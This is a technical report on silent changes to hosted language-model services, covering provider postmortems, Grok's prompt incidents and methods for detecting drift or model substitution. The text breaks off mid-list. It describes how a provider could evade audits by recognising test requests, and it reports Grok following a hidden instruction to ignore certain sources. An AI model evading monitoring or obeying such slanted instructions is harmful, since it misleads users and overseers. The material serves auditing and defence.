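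The second fault began on 25 August with a misconfiguration of servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters and some code had obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. The Opus dates match an earlier notice, quoted by Willison (2025) in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, in which Anthropic attributed 56.5 hours of degraded answers from Opus 4.1 to a rollout of serving software.

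The third fault sometimes made the serving software discard the most likely token. Before drawing a token, the software keeps only enough of the top candidates to make up, typically, 99% or 99.9% of the probability. Sorting a whole vocabulary across tens of chips is slow, so Anthropic found these candidates with an approximate method that should have made mistakes only among the least likely tokens. The mistakes reached the most likely token because of a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the TPUs. In the storm claim, "reject" had a probability of 73% and "approve" 27%. If the fault had removed "reject", "approve" would have been the only candidate left, and the agent would have paid the claim at any temperature, including zero.

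The bug had existed for some time, but a workaround that Anthropic added in December 2024 for a related problem had hidden it. In that problem, the most probable token was occasionally dropped at temperature zero because steps of the calculation using 16-bit numbers and steps using 32-bit numbers could rank different tokens first. In late August 2025 engineers rewrote this part of the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause, which exposed the bug. Anthropic confirmed that it affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and thinks it probably also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

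Whether the bug occurred depended on unrelated details, such as which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. To a customer, this would have looked like ordinary nondeterminism, and rerunning the prompt once would not have shown which it was.

Anthropic wrote that its own tests "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake (quoted in Willison, 2025). The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made it harder to find examples. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody at first connected them with that day's change to the traffic.

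Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an entry on its status page, acknowledged two of the faults on 9 September and credited users' reports with helping to isolate them. It described the routing fault as affecting "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August to 4 September, with more impact from 29 August. That description is fair for most of August but understates the fault when it affected one request in six. Anthropic published the full postmortem on 17 September.

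Specifying a snapshot identifier would not have protected customers from these faults, because they were in the router and the serving software. Error rates also varied widely by host. The routing fault peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI. The other two faults did not affect those platforms. Two insurers using the same model in the same week could therefore have had quite different error rates if they had bought access from different hosts.

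The repair changed the system again. Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one, accepted a small loss of efficiency, and warned that results might differ slightly near the cut-off for unlikely tokens. Customers who had set that cut-off themselves might want to retune it. Even customers whose requests had all gone to the right servers were therefore using a slightly different system in October than in July.

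### Three changes to Grok's instructions

xAI's chatbot Grok, which also replies to posts on the social network X, had three well-known incidents in 2025. In February users who asked Grok 3 for its system prompt found an instruction to ignore sources claiming that Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of the company's founders, blamed an employee who had recently come from OpenAI and had changed the prompt without asking anyone. xAI removed the line after users pointed it out.

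The second incident began at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts on unrelated subjects. xAI said the next day that someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to the X bot's prompt, directing it to give a specific answer on a political topic. The company did not name the person. It responded by publishing its prompts, requiring review before employees could change them, and setting up a team to monitor the bot's answers around the clock.

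In July Grok praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic material. On 12 July xAI attributed this to an update, made at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, to code that runs before the model receives a post. The update restored old instructions that xAI no longer meant to use, such as to match the tone of the post and not to worry about offending people. Grok therefore echoed extremist posts. xAI switched the bot off on the afternoon of 8 July, after about 16 hours, and later removed the old code. The company stressed that the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

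The July case exposes a weakness in xAI's May remedy of publishing its prompts. Outsiders can read the text that the company intends to use, but not what the software assembles when a request arrives. A pinned snapshot would not have helped in any of the three incidents, and people using the bot on X could not choose one. A deployer that sent its own prompt to a Grok model through the API would not have been using the instructions that xAI blamed in May and July.

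All three explanations come from xAI, and nobody outside the company could inspect its change records. Its claim that an individual acted without permission in February and May matters a good deal for responsibility, but users received the answers whether or not the changes were authorized.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

The most detailed account from a provider in 2026 is Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), published on 23 April. By then some customers had cancelled their subscriptions, and a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks", as Fortune (2026) reported. Users told the company they felt "gaslit" by its replies to their complaints.

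Anthropic found three unrelated changes in the program that sits between the user and the model. Between them, they affected Claude Code, an office assistant called Claude Cowork, and the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit other companies use to build their own agents. None of the changes touched the models' weights or the API, so an insurer whose claims agent used the toolkit could have been affected even though the underlying service was working normally.

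The first change concerned effort, a setting that governs how long the model reasons before it answers. More reasoning generally gives better answers, but some users found that Opus 4.6 reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen. On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium, which in its tests had given slightly worse results on most tasks but much shorter waits. Anthropic explained the change in a message inside the program, so this change was not silent. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people left it at medium, and on 7 April the company reversed the decision.

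The second change, on 26 March, was meant to save money and time. During a task, Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back with every new request, so the model has a record of why it made each edit. The provider keeps recently used text in a cache, which makes the next request cheaper, but clears the cache after a period of inactivity. Anthropic decided that Claude Code should drop the old reasoning once when resuming a session that had been idle for more than an hour, because it would have to send everything again anyway.

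Because of a bug, the program kept dropping the agent's earlier reasoning on every turn after the first idle hour. Each request told the API to keep only the latest block of reasoning, and if the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, even the reasoning for the current step was lost. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had acted as it did, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Because the text kept changing, requests also missed the cache, and Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that people were reaching their usage limits too quickly.

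This bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in stale sessions. An unrelated internal experiment made it harder to reproduce, and a change in how the program displayed reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. The engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April. Anthropic later had its own models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

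The third change was an instruction added to the system prompt on 16 April, the day Anthropic released Opus 4.7. Because that model tended to write at length, the instruction limited it to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. After complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, removing one line of the prompt at a time. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 with the instruction in place, and Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April.

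The changes overlapped only partly and affected different users. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the symptoms depended on when people used the tool and which features they used. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but could not at first distinguish them from the usual variation in user feedback. Neither its tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems.

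rentierdigital.xyz's *Claude Code Was Broken for 6 Weeks*, a personal blog post, reports that an AI director at AMD filed an analysis of 6,852 sessions on 2 April, three weeks before the postmortem. The post credits AMD with catching the faults before Anthropic did, but this is hard to judge because Anthropic was already investigating by then and fixed the reasoning bug on 10 April, well before it published anything. The analysis suggests that a customer with enough stored sessions can document a decline without the provider's help.

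Anthropic said it would have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code, test every change to its system prompt on each model, and release risky changes gradually. It also opened an account on X to explain product decisions. Pinning a model snapshot would not have prevented any of the three changes. Claude Code's version number would have been more informative, since the fixes came in numbered releases (2.1.101 for the reasoning bug and 2.1.116 for the prompt). A deployer that builds on a provider's toolkit should log its version number alongside the model name, and keep the prompt and effort setting that the toolkit actually sent.

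OpenAI investigated user reports that Codex, its programming agent, had declined. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) wrote on behalf of the Codex team that it had found no single large problem to explain a steady decline. The team blamed several smaller faults and shifts in behaviour over time, some encouraged by new features such as compaction, which condenses a long session so that the agent can continue it. The users were partly right, but they could not have traced the decline to one change.

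### Which layer changed, and for how long

The table leaves out the GPT-4 study, which compared two versions that customers could tell apart by name.

| Case | What changed | How long it lasted | Would a dated snapshot have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Weights | About 5 days | Yes, through the API |
| Claude, misrouted requests | Router | 30 days until the first fix, 44 until it reached every platform | No |
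| Claude, corrupted output | Server configuration | 3 to 8 days, depending on the model | No |
| Claude, dropped tokens | Sampling code and compiler | About 10 days for Haiku 3.5, 18 for Opus 3 | No |
| Grok, February 2025 | System prompt | Not disclosed | No |
| Grok, May 2025 | System prompt | Less than a day | No |
| Grok, July 2025 | Code that assembles the instructions | 16 hours | No |
| Claude Code, effort | Default setting | 34 days | No |
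| Claude Code, lost reasoning | Agent program | 15 days | No |
| Claude Code, word limits | System prompt | 4 days | No |

Only the GPT-4o update replaced the weights, which are the one layer that a snapshot name fixes, so the insurer could have pinned its model and still have run into most of the problems in the table. Pinning is still useful because providers replace models far more often than they publish postmortems, and a deployer that pins a snapshot avoids those replacements until the provider retires it.

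How quickly a company noticed a fault seems to have depended mostly on how conspicuous the bad answers were. Any reader could see that xAI's chatbot was praising Hitler, and the company acted within a day. OpenAI took about three days to recognise that its model was flattering users. The faults that made Claude somewhat worse at some tasks for some users lasted for weeks, even though many of those users were programmers who could see at once when code failed. The word limits of April 2026 lasted only four days, but Anthropic was already investigating other complaints when it introduced the limits.

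A claims agent's mistakes would be much harder to notice. A customer who receives a rejection letter has no other answer to compare it with and may assume that the policy doesn't cover the damage. If a fault raised the rejection rate by a few percentage points for two weeks, complaints might not rise enough to prompt an investigation. The table includes only changes that people noticed and a company chose to explain, so it can't show how many smaller ones went unrecorded.

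For the March decision, the investigator should still check the provider's status page and postmortems for that date. A published incident is a reason to doubt the decision, but it rarely shows whether the fault affected a particular request. For most of August 2025, a Sonnet 4 request had about a 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server. Anthropic worked out what share of Claude Code users were affected, so it evidently had some record of where messages went. It published only totals, so a customer disputing a single answer would have had to ask the company whether that request was misrouted.

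## Detecting an undisclosed change from outside

Without relying on a provider's announcements, a deployer can check for changes by sending an endpoint the same requests at two different times and comparing the answers. Even an unchanged system can reverse its verdict, so the deployer needs more than one answer from each time. A two-sample test can then assess whether both sets of answers could have come from one system.

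### False alarms and missed changes

The test starts by assuming that nothing has changed, so both sets of answers come from the same distribution, meaning the same probabilities over the possible answers. The tester measures how much the two sets differ and calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, which is the p-value. If the p-value falls below a threshold chosen in advance, often 5%, the tester concludes that the distribution has changed.

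A permutation test is a simple way to find the p-value. Software pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and measures the difference between them, then repeats this many times. If the date of an answer didn't matter, the difference between the real groups should be typical of those between the random ones.

The threshold determines how often the test raises a false alarm. An insurer that tested an unchanged endpoint every hour at a threshold of 5% would get about 438 false alarms a year. A test can also miss a real change. Its power is the chance that it detects a change of a given size. Continuous monitoring involves a tradeoff between false alarms and delay, as *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, because a stricter threshold requires more evidence before the alarm goes off.

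Detecting a small change by counting verdicts takes many runs. In the earlier quantisation example, the insurer would need about 2,000 runs of the claim from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 73% to 69% at a 5% significance level. Researchers have therefore looked for tests that get more information from each request.

### Comparing whole answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares the full text of answers. An auditor collects several answers to each prompt in a set, from both the endpoint and a reference. The reference can be the auditor's own copy of the model or the same endpoint at an earlier date.

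The test measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are by lining them up and counting the positions that hold the same token. "The claim is rejected" and "The claim was rejected" agree in three positions out of four, if each word is one token. The auditor then combines three averages:

$$D = \bar{k}_{\text{reference}} + \bar{k}_{\text{endpoint}} - 2\,\bar{k}_{\text{between}}$$

The first two terms are the average similarity of answers within each set, and the last is the average similarity between answers from different sets. If both sets come from the same distribution, answers are about as similar across sets as within them, so *D* is close to zero. A permutation test shows whether the measured value is too large to be chance.

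In simulations, Gao and colleagues gave the model 25 snippets of Wikipedia at a time to continue, and cut each answer off at 50 tokens. With ten answers per snippet, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models they had quantised or watermarked (a watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the wording). It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

They then tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that hosted Meta's open Llama models in the summer of 2024. To avoid penalising a common and mild form of rounding, they flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of Meta's weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision. The test flagged 11 of the 31. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and the answers from one of them were about as far from those of Meta's weights as the answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo were. Only two of the nine companies, Fireworks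 and Together AI, disclosed optimisations that could alter the output. Together AI's endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

Each of these audits cost less than a dollar, but continuous monitoring adds up. Running the test every hour at GPT-4.1's prices would cost $146 a year per endpoint, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025).

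### Tracking the probability of one token

A single answer reveals only which token the software drew, and very little about the probabilities behind the draw. Some APIs will also return logprobs, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens. Chauvin and colleagues send a prompt consisting of the letter "x", ask for one token of output and record the logprobs of the top 5 to 20 candidates. The values fluctuate slightly between identical requests because of the arithmetic on shared hardware, so the method compares averages:

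$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens observed, and the two *ā<sub>i</sub>* are the average logprobs of token *i* in the first and second periods.

For example, in the storm claim, the quantised system in September gives "reject" a probability of 69% instead of 73% (both figures are invented).

| Reading | March, "reject" | March, "approve" | September, "reject" | September, "approve" |
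|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.319 | −1.299 | −0.374 | −1.164 |
| 2 | −0.311 | −1.321 | −0.365 | −1.185 |
| 3 | −0.308 | −1.328 | −0.377 | −1.157 |
| 4 | −0.316 | −1.306 | −0.368 | −1.178 |
| Average | −0.314 | −1.314 | −0.371 | −1.171 |

The averages differ by 0.057 for "reject" and 0.143 for "approve", so *S* is 0.100. There are 70 ways to divide eight readings into two groups of four. Only the real division and the same division with the groups swapped give a value as large as 0.100, so the p-value is 2/70, or 2.9%. With noise this small, eight requests were enough to detect a shift that would take about 4,000 runs to detect by counting verdicts.

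To measure the sensitivity of logprob tracking, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open models by training them a little further, deleting some weights or adding random noise to the weights. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks an altered model as more different from the original than an unaltered copy, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Logprob tracking scored 0.915 and Model Equality Testing scored 0.670. Hourly logprob tracking would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The researchers designed both logprob tracking and the benchmark, and the largest model they tested had 8 billion weights, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to the much larger models that companies sell. The difference in cost should carry over, because it comes from the number of tokens each method uses.

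### Prompts on which two tokens nearly tie

Most endpoints return no logprobs. For these, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues look for border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely output (*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026).

Near-ties make small changes visible because a low temperature magnifies the gap between two scores. With two candidate tokens, the softmax formula gives the leading one a probability of

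$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g/T}}$$

where *g* is the gap between the scores and *T* the temperature. Suppose a small change to the weights moves the gap from 0 to 0.02. At a temperature of 1, the probability goes from 50% to 50.5%, which nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.01 it goes from 50% to 88%. The storm claim would be a poor probe at that temperature. Quantisation moved its gap ten times as far, from 1 to 0.8, but "reject" would have a probability of practically 100% both before and after.

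In theory two scores should almost never tie exactly. In practice, rounding and the small variations between identical calculations cause some prompts to produce different tokens even at temperature zero, and the method searches for these:

1. Send many prompts, each one token long, three times at temperature zero. Keep the prompts that did not produce the same first token every time.
2. Send up to five of these border inputs 50 times each to get a baseline.
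3. At each later check, send each one three times and compare the frequencies of the tokens with the baseline.

The measure of change is half the sum of the absolute differences in token frequency. If a prompt used to give two tokens equally often and now always gives the first, each frequency has moved by 0.5, so the measure is 0.5. A single prompt is unreliable because an unchanged 50-50 prompt gives the same token three times in a row in a quarter of three-sample checks. Averaging over five prompts reduces the effect of such accidents.

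The researchers found at least one border input on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. On their benchmark of altered models, border-input tracking scored 0.90 and cost $2.20 a year, while a version of Model Equality Testing adapted to temperature zero scored 0.61 at the same cost.

### What monitoring of live endpoints found

Chauvin and colleagues used logprob tracking to follow 189 endpoints for more than four months in 2025, sending each one request an hour. They compared every 24 readings with the next 24. They flagged a suspected change only when *S* exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average.

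| Provider | Endpoints | Combined years of tracking | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Total | 189 | 42.8 | 37 |

These thresholds are so strict that they would have missed the shift in the worked example, which has an *S* of 0.1 and is large enough to change some verdicts. The 37 suspected changes therefore probably undercount the changes that affected answers. There was no list of real changes to check them against, so nobody knows how large the undercount is or how many of the 37 were false alarms.

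Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 were on open-weight models. Much of this reflects the sample, since about four in five endpoints belonged to companies that mainly host such models. The sample makes it harder to explain why OpenAI's endpoints raised no alarms, when about six would be expected at the average rate of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year.

OpenAI's own metadata seems to suggest more frequent changes than logprob tracking does. Some of its API responses include a code called system_fingerprint, which OpenAI describes as identifying the configuration that served the request. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these codes between March and May 2026, always with the same prompt and settings. The snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 returned 129 different codes, and the most common one appeared in only 10% of responses.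 Logprob tracking had flagged no change in that snapshot between June and December 2025. The two studies cover different months, but the most likely explanation is that OpenAI runs a snapshot on many configurations at once and that most of the differences between them barely affect the answers. An insurer that treated every new code as a change would have received alerts throughout the day. OpenAI has marked the field as deprecated and left it out of its newer API.

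The researchers ran border-input tracking once a day on 53 endpoints for 23 days. They flagged an endpoint if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least as long. They flagged eight endpoints, compared with about three expected from the rate found with logprob tracking. The endpoints were different and the rule was looser, so the higher count could mean that the method catches more real changes, that it raises more false alarms, or that some hosts are less stable. Hourly checks would have cost an average of 52 cents per endpoint per year.

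Public evidence confirms one of the eight alarms, which concerned Together AI's announced redirection of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. Two more alarms concerned DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected that model to V3.1 in the same month, and the researchers suggest that these two hosts may have done something similar.

Asking providers about suspected changes settled little. When Chauvin and colleagues wrote to some of them during the logprob study, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Parasail, another host, was more forthcoming in December 2025, when a monitoring system called Stability Monitor flagged one of its endpoints. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports that Parasail's staff confirmed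 that a machine had failed and that they had moved to a different hardware supplier.

Stability Monitor sends 800 short requests every few hours and compares the answers with a baseline. It adds up the evidence from successive checks, so a small but lasting shift eventually triggers an alarm. When Leshin and colleagues lowered the temperature of a test model from 0.7 to 0.6, the system needed 18 checks to detect the change, but it detected a change of model, quantisation or serving software at the next check. In November 2025 it monitored several hosts of the open model Kimi K2. The endpoint run by the model's developer, Moonshot, never triggered an alarm, while DeepInfra's triggered one at nearly every check. The researchers acknowledge that when an endpoint is constantly unstable, as DeepInfra's was, it is hard to tell whether an alarm reflects a change or the usual instability.

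### Whether the model is the one advertised

If a provider has served a cheaper model than the one it sells from the first day, comparison with an earlier baseline would not reveal the substitution. Model-substitution audits check for this by comparing an endpoint with a trusted copy of the advertised model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests the main techniques against a provider that wants to avoid detection.

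Asking a model what it is does not work well. Models can often give their family name but not their size or precision, and a system prompt can instruct them to give a false name. In earlier research, classifiers trained to recognise models by their style distinguished unrelated models with about 98% accuracy. But when Cai and colleagues tested whether classifiers could distinguish a model from its own quantised version, accuracy was about 50%, no better than chance. Standard benchmarks hardly help either. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a widely used test of general knowledge, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%.

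Model Equality Testing did worse here than in the original paper. Its power stayed below 20% against 8-bit versions of the smaller models. The median in the original paper also covered watermarks and coarser rounding, which may explain part of the gap. The test worked better on larger models unless the provider mixed the quantised version with the unquantised one. When the quantised version answered only one request in five, the test did no better than chance. Two later audits, *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) and *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), address such mixtures by estimating what share of requests a substitute answered.

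Logprobs gave the strongest evidence, but they varied with hardware and software, so an auditor cannot demand an exact match. The comparison also requires a copy of the genuine weights. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that needs the weights too, so neither method works for closed models. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software test available to users is reliable against a determined provider. They recommend secure hardware that can certify which model ran, but the provider would have to install it.

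Some unofficial resellers do seem to substitute models. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, audited 24 endpoints at three services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developers do not sell them. Using LLMmap, a tool that matches an endpoint's answers to a library of known models, they found that 11 of the 24 endpoints matched a model other than the one advertised. In a controlled trial with known models, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of endpoints serving the advertised model and missed 5% of substitutions, so errors alone are unlikely to explain 11 mismatches. Model Equality Testing had a similar false-alarm rate in that trial, 4.7%, but missed 18.7% of substitutions.

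A match did not guarantee quality. LLMmap correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, yet the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% there, compared with 84% through Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues could not establish why. An insurer that buys directly from a developer has less reason to fear a swap, but this case shows that something else in the served system can make the right model behave very differently.

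### From an alarm to a disputed decision

If the insurer had been monitoring its endpoint since before March and got an alarm in June, the alarm would not show which layer had changed, because logprob tracking responds to new weights, a new system prompt and new chips alike. At Chutes, one alarm went off because the returned tokens had changed while their probabilities had not, which probably reflects a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens. Some deviations are harmless engineering choices and others may breach a contract. *Ventor-QTest* (2026), another method for checking hosted models, assumes that outside observations alone cannot distinguish the two.

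The alarm also would not show that any claim had been affected, because a model's answer to the letter "x" is unrelated to how it assesses a claim about roof tiles. Even with realistic prompts, the size of a shift is a rough guide to its consequences. When Gao and colleagues compared endpoints on programming tasks, the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. It makes sense to use a cheap monitor to decide when to run an expensive test. After an alarm, the insurer could rerun a fixed set of old claims with their original weather pages and count the verdicts.

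A monitor's failure to detect a change is also weak evidence that nothing changed. For most of August 2025, Anthropic's router sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. If a monitor had sent one request an hour, there was an 82% chance that none would be misrouted on a given day, and a single odd result would barely change an average. A monitor that calls the API directly would also have missed the three Claude Code changes of 2026, because they were made to the program around the model.

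A provider could hide a change by recognising test requests and answering them with the old system. A test that sends "x" every hour is easy to recognise. Ristea and Mavroudis propose two sets of prompts, a public one that anyone can use to repeat the check and a private one that the auditor changes regularly and disguises as normal traffic. If the private prompts show a change and the public ones do not, the provider may have adapted to the public set. Chauvin and colleagues think few providers would risk evading tests, because getting caught would do more damage than an undisclosed update.

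Ordinary product decisions may be a bigger obstacle than deliberate evasion. In 2025 only 164 of 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, or 23%, returned logprobs. Anthropic's API did not return them when Cai and colleagues checked in March 2025. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API, which makes one-token checks more expensive on OpenRouter. Border-input tracking does not need logprobs, but it depends on a very low temperature. Claude Opus 5 rejects a temperature of zero, and Google has deprecated the setting, so the method as published will not work on some of the models that an insurer is most likely to use. On two Amazon endpoints the researchers also could not see the model's first token, because the API withheld the reasoning that came before the answer.

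All these methods need a baseline from before the change. An insurer that starts monitoring when the complaint arrives in September has none for March. Its best hope is that someone else was already monitoring the same endpoint. Leshin and colleagues publish their results on a public website, and Chauvin, who is still monitoring a number of APIs, plans to do the same. An outside record with a clear shift between March and September would make a changed system a more plausible explanation for the two verdicts. But it would not show how the March system would usually have decided this claim, because nobody else was sending it the insurer's prompt.

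## Why identical requests get different answers, and how to prevent it

Sampling is a deliberate source of randomness, and a deployer can reduce it by lowering the temperature if the provider allows it. At temperature zero, the software chooses nothing at random, so if the answers still differ, the computer must have calculated different scores from the same text.

### Rounding and the order of addition

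Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. A computer that keeps three digits can store 1230 and 23.4 exactly, but it has to round their sum, 1253.4, to 1250. Now suppose it has to add 1230 and three copies of 23.4, whose exact total is 1300.2.

| Method | Steps | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One number at a time | 1230 + 23.4 → 1250; 1250 + 23.4 → 1270; 1270 + 23.4 → 1290 | 1290 |
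| In two pairs | 1230 + 23.4 → 1250; 23.4 + 23.4 = 46.8; 1250 + 46.8 → 1300 | 1300 |

Both methods are valid ways to add the four numbers, but they give different totals because they round at different points. Real chips usually keep more than three digits, but a language model adds thousands of numbers at each of many steps. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

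### Why the order changes

A common explanation is thread timing. Language models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), which divide the work among many cores running at once. If each core added its part to a shared total as soon as it finished, the order of addition would depend on how quickly each core finished.

Thinking Machines Lab accepts that some GPU programs behave this way but argues that thread timing is not why language models do. The programs that generate text rarely need a shared total. Each core usually has enough work to compute whole sums by itself, and when software does split a sum, it can combine the parts in a fixed order. The company multiplied the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU, and every result was identical to the last bit, even though the GPU used floating-point numbers and many cores each time.

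The batch, however, does vary. To use its chips efficiently, a server processes several customers' requests together, adding and removing requests as they arrive and finish. A small program called a kernel carries out each operation on the chip, and the method it uses often depends on the size of the batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel that adds four numbers for each request. With one request in the batch, it splits the sum between two cores, so that neither is idle, and then adds the two halves. With four requests, there are enough sums to keep both cores busy, so each core computes whole sums, adding one number at a time. In the example above, the first method gives 1300 and the second gives 1290.

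The insurer's result can therefore depend on how busy the provider's server was. The number of requests from other customers affects the rounding, though their text does not enter the calculation. If the server received the same set of requests again and grouped them in the same way, it would produce the same answers. No customer can arrange that, so the service looks random to each of them. The same thing happens on other kinds of processor.

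### From a rounding error to a different text

A tiny change in the scores matters only when two tokens are almost tied for first place. In the storm claim, "reject" led "approve" by a full point, too large a gap for rounding to reverse. But an agent usually writes other text before its verdict. If two tokens are nearly tied anywhere in that text, rounding can change which one is chosen, and every later token, including the verdict, depends on that choice.

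Thinking Machines Lab measured this variation with Qwen3-235B, a large open model. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and collected 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, where the text gives Feynman's place of birth, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

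Those 8 completions can account for at most 8 of the 80 texts, so at least 72 came from completions that were still identical at token 103 and diverged later. Rounding can only reverse a very small gap, so the model must have scored the two wordings almost equally, and rounding happened to put "Queens" ahead under most of the test conditions. The split of 992 to 8 therefore does not mean that the model gave "Queens" a probability of 99.2%.

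In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time, then again on a server that was also handling other requests. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched for all 512. But once a single token differed, most of the text after it differed too. An investigator comparing two long answers may therefore see quite different explanations of the same decision because of one rounding error.

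### Making the result independent of the batch

A kernel is batch-invariant if it adds a request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels for the three operations where batch size can change that order.

Normalisation is the easiest operation to make batch-invariant. It rescales the list of numbers representing a token so that their typical size stays the same. To do this, a kernel adds up the squares of the numbers. The batch-invariant version always gives a whole list to one core. This leaves some cores idle when the batch is small, but small batches finish quickly anyway.

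Much of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication. Each number in the result is a sum of many products. When the batch is small, standard software may split these sums across cores or switch to a different chip instruction, and either change can alter the order of addition. The batch-invariant version uses one configuration for every batch size. In the company's test, it was about 20% slower than Nvidia's standard library.

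Attention is harder to make batch-invariant. It combines information from earlier tokens, whose intermediate results the server keeps in a cache, and the order of addition can depend on how the server divided up the text as well as on the batch. Computing the sum without splitting it would leave most of the chip idle when the server processes a single request with a long history. The usual method splits the sum into as many equal parts as it takes to keep the chip busy, so 1,000 earlier tokens might become four parts of 250. If the number of parts changes, so does the order of addition. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the parts instead, so it always divides 1,000 tokens into three parts of 256 and one of 232.

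With the new kernels, all 1,000 completions of the Feynman prompt were identical. The company measured the slowdown by generating 1,000 texts of about 100 tokens each with a smaller model on one GPU. This took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first deterministic version, and 42 with a version that had a better attention kernel, which is 62% longer than the standard time.

### Faster methods

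SGLang, a widely used open-source program for serving models, added a deterministic mode based on these kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of 34% with the two faster versions of SGLang's attention kernel. In one test, 50 trials in the normal mode produced 18 different outputs, and the deterministic mode produced one. LMSYS recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility because it was still much slower than the normal mode.

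A deterministic mode of this kind slows down every customer in the batch, including those who do not need it. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together at 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the speed fell to 415. Their alternative, LLM-42, applies the extra work only to the requests that need it:

1. The server generates tokens with the fast standard kernels but does not release them yet.
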